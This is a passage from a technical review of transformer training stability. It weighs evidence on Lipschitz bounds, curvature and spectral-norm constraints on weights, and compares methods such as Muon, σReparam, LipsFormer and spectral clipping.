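Measurements support the second premise better than the inequalities do. Ramasinghe and colleagues estimated the curvature at every training step by power iteration on the Hessian. Each iteration multiplies the Hessian by a vector, which takes about as much compute as two backward passes. They started each estimate from the previous step's result, since the direction of greatest curvature usually turned by less than 0.1 radians per step in a small model, and five iterations then gave a good estimate.

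The transformers in this experiment had 8, 16 or 32 layers and 640 million to 3 billion parameters, and were trained with a peak learning rate of 0.008. Curvature was higher and more erratic in the deeper models. The 16-layer and 32-layer models had sharp curvature spikes while the learning rate was still rising, and both diverged. The 8-layer model trained stably. This is evidence that depth affects stability at a fixed learning rate and that curvature spikes accompany divergence. It doesn't show that the spikes come early enough to serve as a warning.

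A learning rate of 0.008 is also 20 times the value that Ramasinghe and colleagues describe as common for such models. At the common rate, their 16-layer model trained. Both runs can start from the same weights, and therefore the same Lipschitz constant, so predicting which one diverges requires taking the learning rate into account.

Their remedy, architecture warm-up, keeps the network shallow while the learning rate is highest. Half of the layers start with all their weights at zero, apart from the normalisation weights, so they compute the identity. These layers start training once the learning rate has peaked. The next table gives the perplexity of 16-layer models on three text datasets at the peak learning rate of 0.008. The three other methods all limit the attention scores. QK-norm rescales queries and keys to a standard size, QK-clip limits their dot products, and a soft cap squashes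 large scores.

| Method | FineWeb | DCLM | OLMo-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | diverged | 165.6 | diverged |
| QK-norm | 49.9 | 61.6 | diverged |
| QK-clip | diverged | diverged | diverged |
| Soft cap | 51.4 | 43.4 | diverged |
| Architecture warm-up | 25.0 | 22.6 | 18.5 |

At this learning rate, limiting attention alone wasn't enough, but limiting depth was, and only early in training, since the models finished at full depth. These results fit the explanation that instability comes from high curvature combined with a high learning rate. They fit less well with the idea that deep networks are unstable because their Lipschitz constants are large, because the models end training with the full-depth network's constant anyway.

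### Kim and colleagues' runs at a fixed learning rate

The best-known evidence for the third premise comes from Kim and colleagues, who trained transformers to predict the next character of text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences. They used a fixed learning rate, although transformers normally need one that rises and then falls. The table gives the best test loss for three kinds of attention: the usual dot-product attention, the distance-based replacement with a shared query and key matrix, and a contractive version of that replacement, which is divided by its Lipschitz bound.

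| Layers | Dot-product | Distance-based | Distance-based, contractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 4 | 1.032 | 1.040 | 1.135 |
| 6 | 1.021 | 1.023 | 1.103 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | failed | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 14 | failed | 1.018 | 1.039 |
| 16 | failed | 1.027 | 1.029 |
| 18 | failed | 1.034 | 1.031 |

Models with dot-product attention failed to train beyond 10 layers, while both Lipschitz versions trained at 18, the most that fit on one GPU. The distance-based models trained at every depth the contractive models did, although they were not contractions. So if the Lipschitz property helped, the constant did not need to be below 1.

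There are two problems with reading this as an effect of the Lipschitz constant. The first is that Kim and colleagues' transformer is a post-LN design, so from the second block onwards its dot-product attention also has a finite Lipschitz constant. The experiment therefore doesn't compare a network with a finite Lipschitz constant to one without.

The second problem is that the initial weights differed. Kim and colleagues drew the weights of the distance-based layers from a range of ±0.0028, and those of the dot-product layers from a range of at least ±0.03, more than ten times as wide. An attention branch multiplies several of these matrices together, so the residual blocks with distance-based attention began close to the identity, which is well known to stabilise deep networks. To separate the two explanations, we would need dot-product models with equally small initial weights.

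Dot-product models with more than five layers were also unstable under a learning rate that rises and then falls, but Kim and colleagues could train them by tuning the schedule, though with somewhat higher loss. This again suggests that whether a sensitive design fails depends on the learning rate.

### The ablation without normalisation

Newhouse and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because the diverging run and the stable ones share an architecture. They started from a fast public recipe for training a small GPT-2-style model and removed layer normalisation, query and key normalisation, and the squashing of the output logits. They also averaged each branch with its input and divided attention scores by d_k. The cap in the table is the largest norm allowed for each weight matrix, measured by root-mean-square size.

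| Model (145 million parameters) | Cap on weights | Proven Lipschitz bound | Largest activation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 148,480 | trained |
| Without normalisation | none | none | undefined | diverged |
| Without normalisation | 1 | 10 | 14 | trained |
| Without normalisation | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ to 10¹³⁴ | 71 to 292 | trained |
| Without normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 160 | trained |

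The comparison of the uncapped and capped models supports the claim that capping the weights prevented divergence in this design, but not that a larger bound means a greater risk of divergence. Every capped run trained, even as the bound rose from 10 to 10²⁶⁴. Among the three methods of enforcing a cap of 8, the one with the largest bound, 10¹³⁴, had a largest activation of 103, while one with a bound of 10¹¹⁰ reached 292. The ordinary transformer has no proven bound and trained as well as any.

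"None" in the table means that the run had no preset limit. Until the uncapped run failed, its weights were finite, and so was its Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs. If the constant predicted divergence, it would have passed some critical value shortly before the uncapped run failed and stayed below that value in the capped runs. We can't tell from the final bounds whether this happened.

Capping the weights limits the size of the activations as well as the Lipschitz constant. Newhouse and colleagues ran the matrix multiplications in an 8-bit number format, which represents a narrow range of values, so an activation that grows too large may cause errors even if it would be harmless in exact arithmetic. The ablation can't separate the effect of avoiding these errors from the effect of reducing sensitivity.

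### A predictor with an AUROC of 0.995

Two groups have recently forecast failures using spectral properties of a network that depend on its actual inputs. If large measured sensitivities predict divergence, the link should appear in their results.

Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, compute a risk score for a network before training starts. They pass a batch of inputs through the network, rescale the hidden states so that every direction has the same variance, and fit, for each layer, the linear map that best turns the states entering the layer into those leaving it. The eigenvalues of this map describe how the layer stretches or shrinks different patterns. The risk score is the near-unit mass, the share of eigenvalues with absolute value between 0.9 and 1.05. They argue that a layer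 with many such eigenvalues barely dampens anything, so optimisation noise persists from layer to layer.

The reported AUROC for this score is 0.995, from 214 runs on a synthetic recall task with six normalisation schemes. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging run has a higher score than a randomly chosen stable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A run counted as diverged if its loss ever exceeded 50 or its gradient norm exceeded 500.

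| Normalisation | Runs | Diverged | Near-unit mass | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 25 | 0 | 0.16 | 2.29 |
| Post-LN | 69 | 0 | 0.66 | 7.48 |
| RMSNorm | 12 | 0 | 0.16 | 2.28 |
| DeepNorm | 12 | 0 | 0.00 | 3.94 |
| SubLN | 12 | 0 | 0.13 | 2.23 |
| None | 84 | 81 | 0.80 | 1.11 |

All 81 runs that diverged lacked normalisation, as did only three of the 133 stable runs. Scoring runs only by whether they lack normalisation would therefore rank every diverging run above 130 stable runs and tie it with the other three, giving an AUROC of (130 + 1.5)/133, or 0.989. The spectral score's AUROC is 0.006 higher. If it ranks every unnormalised run above every normalised one, as the averages suggest, the whole improvement comes from comparing the 81 diverging runs with the three stable unnormalised ones. The headline figure therefore mostly reflects the difference between normalised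 and unnormalised models.

The last column fits the third premise even less well. It gives the spectral radius, the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue, which is lowest in the group that diverged. Post-LN models had a radius of 7.48, and every eigenvalue in the DeepNorm models was above the near-unit range, yet none of these runs diverged. These eigenvalues come from a linear fit in rescaled coordinates, so they aren't Lipschitz constants, but they measure the kind of growth that is dangerous according to the Lipschitz argument.

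A residual network whose branches all start at zero initially computes the identity, so all its eigenvalues are 1 and its near-unit mass gives it the highest possible risk score. Yet starting from the identity is a known method for training deep networks without normalisation.

A fairer test would compare runs with the same normalisation. Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues have suitable runs, since 11 of their 72 baseline pre-LN language models diverged, but their headline AUROC doesn't cover them.

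Their interventions are more informative, because each comparison holds the normalisation fixed. They trained unnormalised transformers at high learning rates, with 24 runs per method:

- With no stabilisation, 16 runs diverged.
- With gradient clipping, which scales down large gradients, 14 diverged at a threshold of 1.
- With a penalty on the Jacobian, 11 diverged.
- With spectral normalisation of the weights, 10 diverged.
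- With a penalty that discourages eigenvalues above 1.05 and moves the near-unit mass towards a target, 3 diverged.

The drop from 16 to 10 with spectral normalisation is in the direction the Lipschitz argument predicts but could be chance, while the drop to 3 is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. The same penalty reduced the number of diverging pre-LN language models from 11 to 3 of 72. So controlling how the layers act on real data seems to help, even though the initial score is a doubtful predictor of divergence.

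### Alignment with the top singular vector

In *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) monitor a network during training. For one weight matrix, they compute the top right singular vector, which is the input direction the matrix stretches most, and then the cosine between this vector and each input in a batch. In a healthy layer, some cosines are positive and others negative. If nearly all have the same sign, the layer responds to different inputs in the same way.

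This measurement helps relate Lipschitz bounds to actual behaviour. The spectral norm is the most a matrix can amplify any input, and the alignment measures how much of the real input lies in the direction amplified most.

They studied two failures, each alongside a stable run. Both models use normalisation, so the method does more than detect its absence.

| | GPT-2-style model | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
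| Cause of failure | a fast attention implementation in 16-bit precision | a learning rate five times that of the stable run |
| Loss explosion | about step 11,000 | about step 647 |
| Mean cosine shifts to about −0.2 | by step 6,671 | by step 76 |
| Spectral norm of the weights | 7.5 in the stable run | about 2.5 before the failure |

The spectral norms contradict a simple version of the third premise. A norm of 7.5 was harmless in one model, while a norm of 2.5 preceded a failure in the other. Within each pair, the failing run's norm eventually separated from the stable run's, so a rise relative to a known healthy baseline is informative, but an engineer with only one run has no such baseline. Qiu and colleagues found the same problem with the largest activation. In the GPT-2-style model, the gradient norm fell from 0.08 to 0.01 as the failure approached.

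The GPT-2 failure also shows that the exact Lipschitz constant can't fully explain why training diverges. The fast implementation computes the same mathematical function as ordinary attention, apart from rounding, so it has the same Lipschitz constant. Sensitivity may still contribute, because a sensitive network amplifies rounding errors.

Alignment gave an earlier warning than the other signals, but the evidence is limited. It comes from only two failures, and Qiu and colleagues chose which layer to examine by finding where the spectral norm had grown abnormally. An engineer running the method live would need to watch many layers, and two stable runs are too few to estimate how often one of them would raise a false alarm. The theoretical explanation is also weaker than it looks. Qiu and colleagues prove approximately, for ReLU networks without attention, that the spectral norm grows when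 the inputs are almost parallel to the top singular vector, which means a cosine near 1 or −1, but the warning appeared at an average cosine of −0.2.

### High softmax sensitivity in stable runs

Emadi directly measured the softmax sensitivity θ, a factor of the Lipschitz bound that is at most 1, in the 774-million-parameter models. In all three pre-LN runs, the median θ was at least 0.995 in every sampled layer at every checkpoint.

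These runs all reached a loss of about 4.5 with few gradient spikes, so they were stable by the usual standard. But they lasted only 2,000 steps, so they could not have shown failures that appear late in training, like the one at step 11,000 in the GPT-2-style model.

In the post-LN runs, θ was also close to 1, and two of the three stalled, so θ can't be used to tell successful runs from failed ones. It stays near its maximum of 1 partly because it falls far below that only when a single token takes most of the weight. In the pre-LN runs, the average largest weight in a row rose only from 0.010 to 0.174.

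This rules out the softmax by itself as a warning sign. Other forms of the third premise could still hold, because θ is only one part of attention's sensitivity. The bound also depends on the sizes of the inputs and weight matrices, which could differ between stable and unstable runs.

### Settling without contraction

If every step of a process is a contraction, the process must settle, but it can also settle when its steps are not contractions. For example, a step that replaces (x, y) with (g·y, x/25) has spectral norm g when g is at least 1/25, so the contraction condition guarantees settling only when g is below 1. However, every two steps multiply both numbers by g/25, so the process settles for every g below 25. With g = 10, the pair (0, 1) grows tenfold to (10, 0) on the first step, then becomes (0, 0.4), (4, 0) and (0, 0.16) as it decays to zero.

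The operator norm is the largest factor by which a disturbance can grow in one step, and the spectral radius is its growth factor per step in the long run. For g = 10, the operator norm is 10 and the spectral radius is about 0.63.

*Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* describes the same pattern in small transformers that pass the hidden state through the same block many times, each time adding a scaled-down copy of the old state to the block's output. When the scaling factor was the same for every entry, every confirmed fixed point had an operator norm above 1 and a spectral radius below 1, so the states were locally stable although the map was not a contraction. The study also shrank the state until the block's local sensitivity reached about 980. Small disturbances then grew by up to 147 times over the next eight iterations, but every trajectory tested returned to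 its original fixed point. Some random initialisations didn't settle within 20,000 iterations.

These experiments iterate a network with fixed weights, but training is also a recurrence, so the distinction between operator norm and spectral radius applies there too. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, the two are equal because the Hessian is symmetric, and 2 divided by the curvature is an exact threshold for the learning rate. They differ once momentum is added. With momentum 0.9 and a learning rate of 1 divided by the curvature, one step acts on the current and previous weights with an operator norm of about 1.5 and a spectral radius of about 0.95. A step can therefore move two runs further apart even though they eventually converge. Requiring every training step to be a contraction in the Euclidean norm would rule out this standard, stable setting.

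### Which version survives

A large proven bound does not predict divergence. Ordinary transformers have infinite or astronomically large bounds, and they usually train. The capped models with bounds of 10¹⁰⁵ and 10²⁶⁴ also trained. Because nearly every useful model has an enormous bound, a large bound can't identify the few models that fail.

Enforcing bounds at every training step can keep the loss from growing without limit. Suppose fixed limits on the embeddings and all weight matrices keep every logit between −B and B. The cross-entropy loss on a token is then at most 2B + log V, where V is the vocabulary size. With B = 10 and V = 50,000, that is about 31. In exact arithmetic, this bound holds at any learning rate, though the loss can still jump around below it or fail to fall. The guarantee is useful only when the limits are small. Newhouse and colleagues' model with a cap of 1 has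 a meaningful guarantee, since no activation can exceed a root-mean-square size of 1. For the model with a cap of 16, the proven limits are too loose to explain why training was stable.

A small Lipschitz constant that is not enforced is not sufficient even in this sense. In the earlier one-weight example, too high a learning rate soon made a tiny constant enormous.

Measured sensitivity is the most promising predictor, provided that it includes the sensitivity of the loss to the weights and is compared with the learning rate. The curvature spikes in Ramasinghe and colleagues' diverging runs and the alignment shifts that Qiu and colleagues observed are consistent with this, but both groups examined a handful of runs whose outcomes they already knew. A decisive test would train many copies of one normalised architecture, record the measurement at a fixed early step, and count the missed failures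 and false alarms.

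## Bounding the spectral norm of every weight matrix

The most direct way to control a network's Lipschitz constant is to limit the spectral norm of every weight matrix throughout training. The composition rule then gives a Lipschitz bound for every branch, provided the inputs to attention are bounded.

Any matrix W has a singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are perpendicular output directions, and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, which are the factors by which W stretches each input direction. The spectral norm is the largest singular value.

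Newhouse and colleagues compared seven methods that change a matrix's singular values but not its singular vectors. The table shows the result of applying each method once to a matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.2, with a limit of 1 and a decay of 10% per step.

| Method | Effect on the singular values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | shrinks all by 10% | 2.7, 0.9, 0.18 |
| Spectral weight decay | shrinks the largest by 10% | 2.7, 1, 0.2 |
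| Spectral normalisation | divides all by the largest | 1, 0.33, 0.07 |
| Spectral hammer | sets the largest to the limit | 1, 1, 0.2 |
| Spectral hard cap | lowers all above the limit to the limit | 1, 1, 0.2 |
| Spectral soft cap | approximates the hard cap with a polynomial | 1.6, 0.94, 0.2 |
| Orthogonalisation | sets all to 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Spectral normalisation was introduced for generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. If the discriminator separates the two perfectly, its gradient with respect to the images vanishes and the generator stops learning. Otherwise, the gradient can be arbitrarily large. In *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) therefore divided every matrix in the discriminator by its spectral norm, estimated by power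 iteration. With ReLU activations, the product bound on the discriminator's Lipschitz constant is then 1.

Spectral normalization makes division by the spectral norm part of the network, so training adjusts a raw matrix W while the network computes with W/‖W‖. Multiplying W by 10 doesn't change the network's output, so the gradient has no component along W. Newhouse and colleagues instead overwrite the weights after every training step.

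Division also shrinks singular values that were already within the bound. The singular value of 0.2 falls to 0.07, so the matrix scales inputs in that direction almost to zero. Orthogonalisation raises the same value to 1, and Miyato and colleagues object that this destroys the information in the singular values. Capping changes only the values above the bound.

Spectral weight decay shrinks the largest singular value but sets no limit in advance, because the norm settles where the decay balances the gradient updates. The spectral hammer sets a limit but corrects only one singular value per step. If the singular values were 3, 2 and 0.2, one step would change them to 1, 2 and 0.2, and the spectral norm would still be 2.

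### Capping with matrix multiplications

Computing a singular value decomposition at every step is slow on the chips that train large networks, which are fastest at multiplying matrices. Odd polynomials of W avoid the decomposition because they need only matrix multiplications. If W = UΣVᵀ, then WWᵀW = UΣ³Vᵀ, so WWᵀW has the same singular vectors as W, with each singular value cubed. Any linear combination aW + bWWᵀW therefore applies the polynomial aσ + bσ³ to every singular value σ.

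For example, repeatedly applying 1.5x − 0.5x³ moves any value between 0 and √3 towards 1. Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80, 0.94 and 1.00. The process converges to UVᵀ, the matrix sign of W, whose singular values are all 1.

The hard cap uses the identity

min(σ, 1) = ½(1 + σ − |1 − σ|).

For σ = 3 this gives ½(1 + 3 − 2) = 1, and for σ = 0.2 it gives ½(1 + 0.2 − 0.8) = 0.2. An absolute value is a number times its sign, so two matrix sign computations are enough to build the cap. The polynomial approximation has a small error that doesn't shrink as the learning rate falls, so it can accumulate late in training.

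The soft cap replaces each singular value x by y = x − αx³ and then y by y + αy³. Newhouse and colleagues choose α at every step so that the cap exactly undoes the largest increase that one update can cause. With a spectral norm limit of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay, an update of spectral norm 0.1 can push a singular value from 1 to 1.1, and α ≈ 0.16 brings it back to 1. They prove that, with α chosen this way, a matrix that starts within the limit stays within it.

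The starting condition matters because the polynomial can correct small overshoots but not singular values far above the limit. In the table, the soft cap with this α turns 3 into −1.6, which means a singular value of 1.6 with its output direction reversed.

On a three-layer network that classifies small images, spectral normalisation and the two caps came within one percentage point of the accuracy of ordinary weight decay, and the other methods came within four. The hammer did not hold its limit during the 50 epochs of training, so Newhouse and colleagues used only normalisation and the two caps in their transformers. The bounds from these three methods are known before training starts and hold throughout it.

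### Why the optimiser matters

Whether a limit is easy to hold depends on how far one training step can move the norm. Muon takes a running average of the gradients, computes its matrix sign O, and subtracts O times the learning rate η. Since every singular value of O is at most 1, the update has a spectral norm of at most η. With weight decay λ, a step is

W_new = (1 − ηλ)W − ηO.

By the triangle inequality,

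‖W_new‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖W‖ + η.

Subtracting 1/λ from both sides gives

‖W_new‖ − 1/λ ≤ (1 − ηλ)(‖W‖ − 1/λ).

If ηλ is below 1, a norm that starts below 1/λ never exceeds it, and one that starts above 1/λ approaches it at a geometric rate or faster. With λ = 0.1, the bound is 10, because at that norm the decay removes η and the update can add at most η.

The learning rate affects how fast the norm approaches the limit, but not the limit itself. With η = 0.01, the excess over the limit shrinks by at least 0.1% per step. A norm of 30 would fall to at most 17.4 after 1,000 steps and at most 10.1 after 5,000. Newhouse and colleagues credit this observation to Pethick and colleagues (2025).

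The argument is much weaker for Adam, which scales each entry of the update separately and so doesn't control its spectral norm. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound for an idealised Adam update to a square matrix of width w. If the noise in each entry of the gradient is as large as the signal, the update's spectral norm is at least √(w/2) times the learning rate. For w = 1,024, that is 22.6 times the learning rate, so the same derivation can't guarantee any limit below 226 for λ = 0.1, and this figure grows with width.

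Newhouse and colleagues trained 1,600 small image classifiers and 800 small transformers to compare the two optimisers. With weight decay or spectral normalisation, Muon reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW, the version of Adam with this kind of weight decay. They suggest that the fixed size of Muon's updates explains the difference. With AdamW, only the hammer was competitive, probably because Adam's updates concentrate in a few directions.

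### Muon's implicit constraint

Weight decay usually acts as a soft penalty, but with Muon it acts as a hard limit on the size of the weights. Suppose a single weight w has loss ½(w − 25)² and λ = 0.1. For one number, Muon's update is a step of size η in the direction that lowers the loss. The weight rises to 10, where the decay of 0.1 × 10 × η cancels the step. If the target is 5 instead of 25, the step is always larger than the decay on the way there, so the weight reaches 5 and stays within about η of it. With an ordinary squared penalty of the same strength, the weight would settle at about 4.5.

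Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, proved the general result that Muon with weight decay minimises the training loss subject to ‖W‖ ≤ 1/λ, in the sense that the weights converge to a point satisfying the standard conditions for a constrained optimum. At that point, either the gradient is zero, or ‖W‖ = 1/λ and the loss could fall, to first order, only if ‖W‖ exceeded 1/λ. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

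The proof assumes a smooth loss, gradient noise with bounded variance, and learning rates that shrink in a particular way over infinitely many steps. Real training runs meet these conditions only roughly, but the norm bound holds without them because it follows from the triangle inequality alone.

A second proof views Muon as a Frank–Wolfe method, a classical technique for optimising within a convex set. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) attributes this result to Sfyraki and Wang. The update is the same as

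W_new = (1 − ηλ) W + ηλ (−O/λ),

which is a weighted average of the current matrix and a matrix of norm at most 1/λ. An average of two matrices within the limit is also within the limit.

Many models therefore already train under a spectral-norm constraint, though usually a loose one. Implementations often multiply Muon's updates by a factor R, which raises the limit to R/λ. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists a widely used factor of 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's larger dimension. With this factor and λ = 0.1, the limit for a square matrix of width 1,024 is 64.

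Even a limit of 10 gives only a weak bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant. A feed-forward branch with two matrices of norm 10 can have a Lipschitz constant of 100, so the bound for 24 ordinary feed-forward blocks is 101²⁴, or about 10⁴⁸, before counting attention. Muon usually doesn't train the embeddings or the final prediction layer, so the implicit limit doesn't cover them.

### σReparam and attention entropy

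Two designs from 2023, before Muon existed, were meant to stabilise transformers by controlling spectral norms. Zhai and colleagues, at Apple, studied the entropy of attention, −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ are one token's attention weights. The entropy is log T when the weights are equal over T tokens and 0 when one token has all the weight. They noticed that very low entropy and unstable training tend to occur together, and called the fall to very low entropy "entropy collapse".

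They proved a lower limit on the entropy that depends on a quantity s. If X is the table of tokens, s is the spectral norm of the product of the key and query matrices, multiplied by the spectral norm of XXᵀ. For 100 tokens, the maximum entropy is 4.61, and the lower limit is 4.60 for s = 1, 2.48 for s = 5 and 0.05 for s = 10. Some inputs reach the lower limit exactly. Large query and key matrices therefore make entropy collapse possible but not inevitable.

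Zhai and colleagues tested whether sharper attention causes instability by multiplying all the attention scores of a vision transformer by 10 partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, the attention entropy fell almost to zero, the curvature of the loss exceeded the stability threshold, and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, the entropy fell less, the curvature stayed below the threshold, and the model recovered, but with lower accuracy. This is good evidence that large scores can cause instability, depending on the timing.

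Their remedy, σReparam, replaces the matrix of every linear layer by

Ŵ = γ W / ‖W‖,

where γ is a learned number that starts at 1. The norm of Ŵ is |γ|, so **the bound is not strict**: training can raise γ as far as it likes. The method mainly slows the growth. Adam changes γ by roughly the learning rate per step at any width, whereas it can change the norm of an ordinary matrix of width 1,024 more than 20 times as fast.

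Zhai and colleagues trained a standard vision transformer on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images with eight settings of learning rate, batch size and warm-up. Training diverged in seven of them. With σReparam and no layer normalisation, all eight converged, with an average accuracy of 81.4%. In machine translation, σReparam also made it possible to train post-LN models with 100 encoder and 100 decoder layers.

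Without the learned scale, σReparam reduces to strict spectral normalisation with a limit of 1. This also trained stably but reached only 69.8%, compared with 81.9% for σReparam with the same number of epochs and type of optimiser.

Controlling how quickly the norms grow was therefore enough for stability in these experiments, without a strict Lipschitz bound. The σReparam models without layer normalisation have no Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because nothing limits the size of the tokens that enter dot-product attention.

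### LipsFormer

*LipsFormer* makes a stronger claim, that Lipschitz continuity is "a more essential property to ensure training stability" than practical tricks such as learning rate warm-up. It replaces four parts of a vision transformer, using CenterNorm, cosine-similarity attention, initial weight matrices with a spectral norm of 1, and a learned weight α on each residual branch that starts at a small value such as 0.1 or 0.2.

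**The bound holds only at initialisation.** Nothing limits the weight matrices or α during training, although the paper notes that one could constrain them. The main theorem is the usual bound for scaled branches. If α is 1 divided by the number of residual blocks, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most e^κ, where κ is the largest Lipschitz constant of any branch.

This bound is too loose to explain the results. For 49 tokens in one attention head, with every norm and scale equal to 1, one term of the paper's bound on κ is 2 × 49 × 48 = 4,704, which makes e^κ larger than 10²⁰⁰⁰. The smallest model has 25 blocks, so the theorem also requires α to be at most 0.04, well below the values in the experiments. Newhouse and colleagues add that the official code may make any bound impossible, because it sets to zero the small constant that prevents division by zero when normalising queries and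 keys.

The evidence for the claim comes from replacing one component at a time. Each model trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet without warm-up.

| Change to the design | Accuracy or outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 81.6% |
| Layer normalisation | did not converge |
| No normalisation | 80.3% |
| Dot-product attention | diverged |
| Distance-based attention | 81.3% |
| α starts at 0.3 | 81.3% |
| α starts at 0.4 | diverged |
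| Standard (Xavier) initial weights | 81.6% |

The failures with layer normalisation and dot-product attention fit the Lipschitz explanation, but they occurred in a network built around the other replacements and trained with only one learning rate schedule. Ordinary vision transformers use both components and train well with warm-up. The spectral initialisation made no difference, so this experiment does not support limiting the norms of the initial matrices.

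After 300 epochs, the smallest model reached 83.5%, compared with 82.7% for the design it was based on. We can't attribute this gain to Lipschitz continuity either, because *LipsFormer* also adds convolutions, which raised accuracy by 0.9 points in the 100-epoch tests, and the model is slightly larger.

### The Spectral Sphere Optimizer

The Spectral Sphere Optimizer of Xie, Luo and colleagues constrains both the weights and the updates. Its starting point is maximal update parametrisation (μP), a set of scaling rules intended to keep activations, and the changes to them, the same size as a network becomes wider. The rules require the spectral norms of both the weights and the updates to stay proportional to √(d_out/d_in), which means a constant norm in the root-mean-square sense. Muon satisfies the requirement for updates but lets the weights drift. Each step of the new optimiser has four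 parts:

1. Power iteration estimates the largest singular value of W and its directions u and v.
2. The optimiser rescales W so that its norm is R = c√(d_out/d_in), where c is a constant.
3. It finds the update O of spectral norm 1 that lowers the loss fastest among those that, to first order, leave ‖W‖ unchanged. That condition is uᵀOv = 0. The solution is the matrix sign of G + m·uvᵀ, where G is the averaged gradient. Since uᵀOv never falls as m rises, a bisection search finds the right m.
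4. It subtracts ηR·O from W.

**The bound holds throughout training, up to a small tolerance.** The network computes with the weights from step 4, before the next rescaling, so the norm can exceed R by up to a fraction η, which is 0.5% at the main experiments' learning rate of 0.005. Power iteration adds a small error. Xie, Luo and colleagues also describe a variant that moves the norm slightly towards R at each step, which enforces the limit approximately.

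Unlike a cap, the rescaling also keeps the norm from falling below R. Because the rescaling already limits the size of these matrices, Xie, Luo and colleagues turn off weight decay for them.

The models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of text. Muon reached AdamW's final loss in 12% fewer steps and the Spectral Sphere Optimizer in 19% fewer, even though the learning rate was the best one for AdamW. The table also includes MuonSphere, which rescales the weights but uses Muon's ordinary update in place of step 3.

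| Optimiser | Average accuracy on eight benchmarks | Time per step compared with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 54.75% | −2.1% |
| Muon | 55.26% | – |
| MuonSphere | 56.19% | +1.0% |
| Spectral Sphere | 56.35% | +11.5% |

MuonSphere achieves most of the improvement over Muon, so simply rescaling the weights seems to account for it. Searching for the exact direction adds only 0.16 points, too little to be very confident that it helps, and takes most of the additional time. Xie, Luo and colleagues recommend MuonSphere when that time matters.

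When the model was extended from 28 to 200 layers to test stability, AdamW had frequent loss spikes, while the Spectral Sphere Optimizer had the lowest and smoothest training loss. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the largest attention activations under AdamW grew to about 100 times those under the spectral optimisers. These are the best results so far for constraining weight norms in large models.

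But the test doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. AdamW computes its updates differently from the Spectral Sphere Optimizer, as well as leaving the weights unconstrained, and Muon, which doesn't constrain the weights either, was also more stable than AdamW at 200 layers. The 1.7-billion-parameter model keeps both layer normalisation before each branch and query-key normalisation, so the experiments don't show that weight constraints can replace normalisation.

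The limits on the matrices don't give a useful Lipschitz bound for the network either. Its feed-forward branches use SwiGLU, which multiplies two functions of the same input and has no Lipschitz constant unless the input is bounded. According to the ICML 2026 lay summary of *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, the optimiser guarantees that internal values never become unstable. But in the paper itself, Xie, Luo and colleagues found that the residual stream, the running sum carried by the skip path, remains the main source of extreme values.

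### Limiting only the updates

*Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping*, also from ICML 2026, suggests that we may not need to constrain the weights directly. It caps the singular values of the updates from AdamW and several other optimisers. This improved validation loss for every optimiser tested, and the trained models had smaller weight norms. The smaller norms fit the weight-decay argument, which applies to any optimiser whose updates have a bounded spectral norm.

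Zhao (2026), in *Towards a Principled Muon under μP*, goes further and keeps the weight norm constant without weight decay or rescaling. The method, Muon++, first removes from the averaged gradient every component that involves the top singular directions u and v, and then takes the matrix sign. The resulting update leaves the largest singular value S untouched. It can raise the other singular values, but by at most ηS. The norm therefore stays exactly S as long as

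ηS ≤ S − σ₂,

where σ₂ is the second-largest singular value. For a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.2, any learning rate up to 0.8 is safe. At 0.9, the smaller value could rise to 1.1 and become the new norm.

The condition is hard to meet for large matrices because their top singular values are close together. Zhao suggests that Muon++ is adequate for widths up to about 4,096 if the learning rate is small enough. Random-matrix theory gives a rough idea of how small it must be. In a square matrix of width w with random initial weights, the two largest singular values typically differ by about 0.65·w^(−2/3) of the norm, which is 0.6% for a width of 1,024 and 0.25% for 4,096. A learning rate of 0.005, as in the experiments of Xie, Luo and colleagues, would violate the condition at width 4,096. The gap can also shrink during training, since the updates can raise σ₂ while S stays fixed.

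Violating the condition only removes the guarantee. A typical update is not aligned with the second singular direction, so σ₂ should usually rise much more slowly than the worst case allows. Zhao also argues that the gap tends to widen late in training, when learning rates are low, but reports no training runs that test these expectations. For very wide models, the proposed method rescales the weights after each update, while MuonSphere rescales them before each update.

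## Bounding the final prediction layer

Most methods that limit weight matrices, including Muon with weight decay and the Spectral Sphere Optimizer of Xie, Luo and colleagues, skip the last one. Yet every prediction and gradient passes through this layer, so limiting it affects the whole network.

The layer multiplies the last hidden vector h, which has d entries, by a matrix E with one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary:

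z = Eh.

Row i of E is the output vector of token i, and its dot product with h is that token's logit. Let p be the resulting probabilities.

### Sensitivity in both directions

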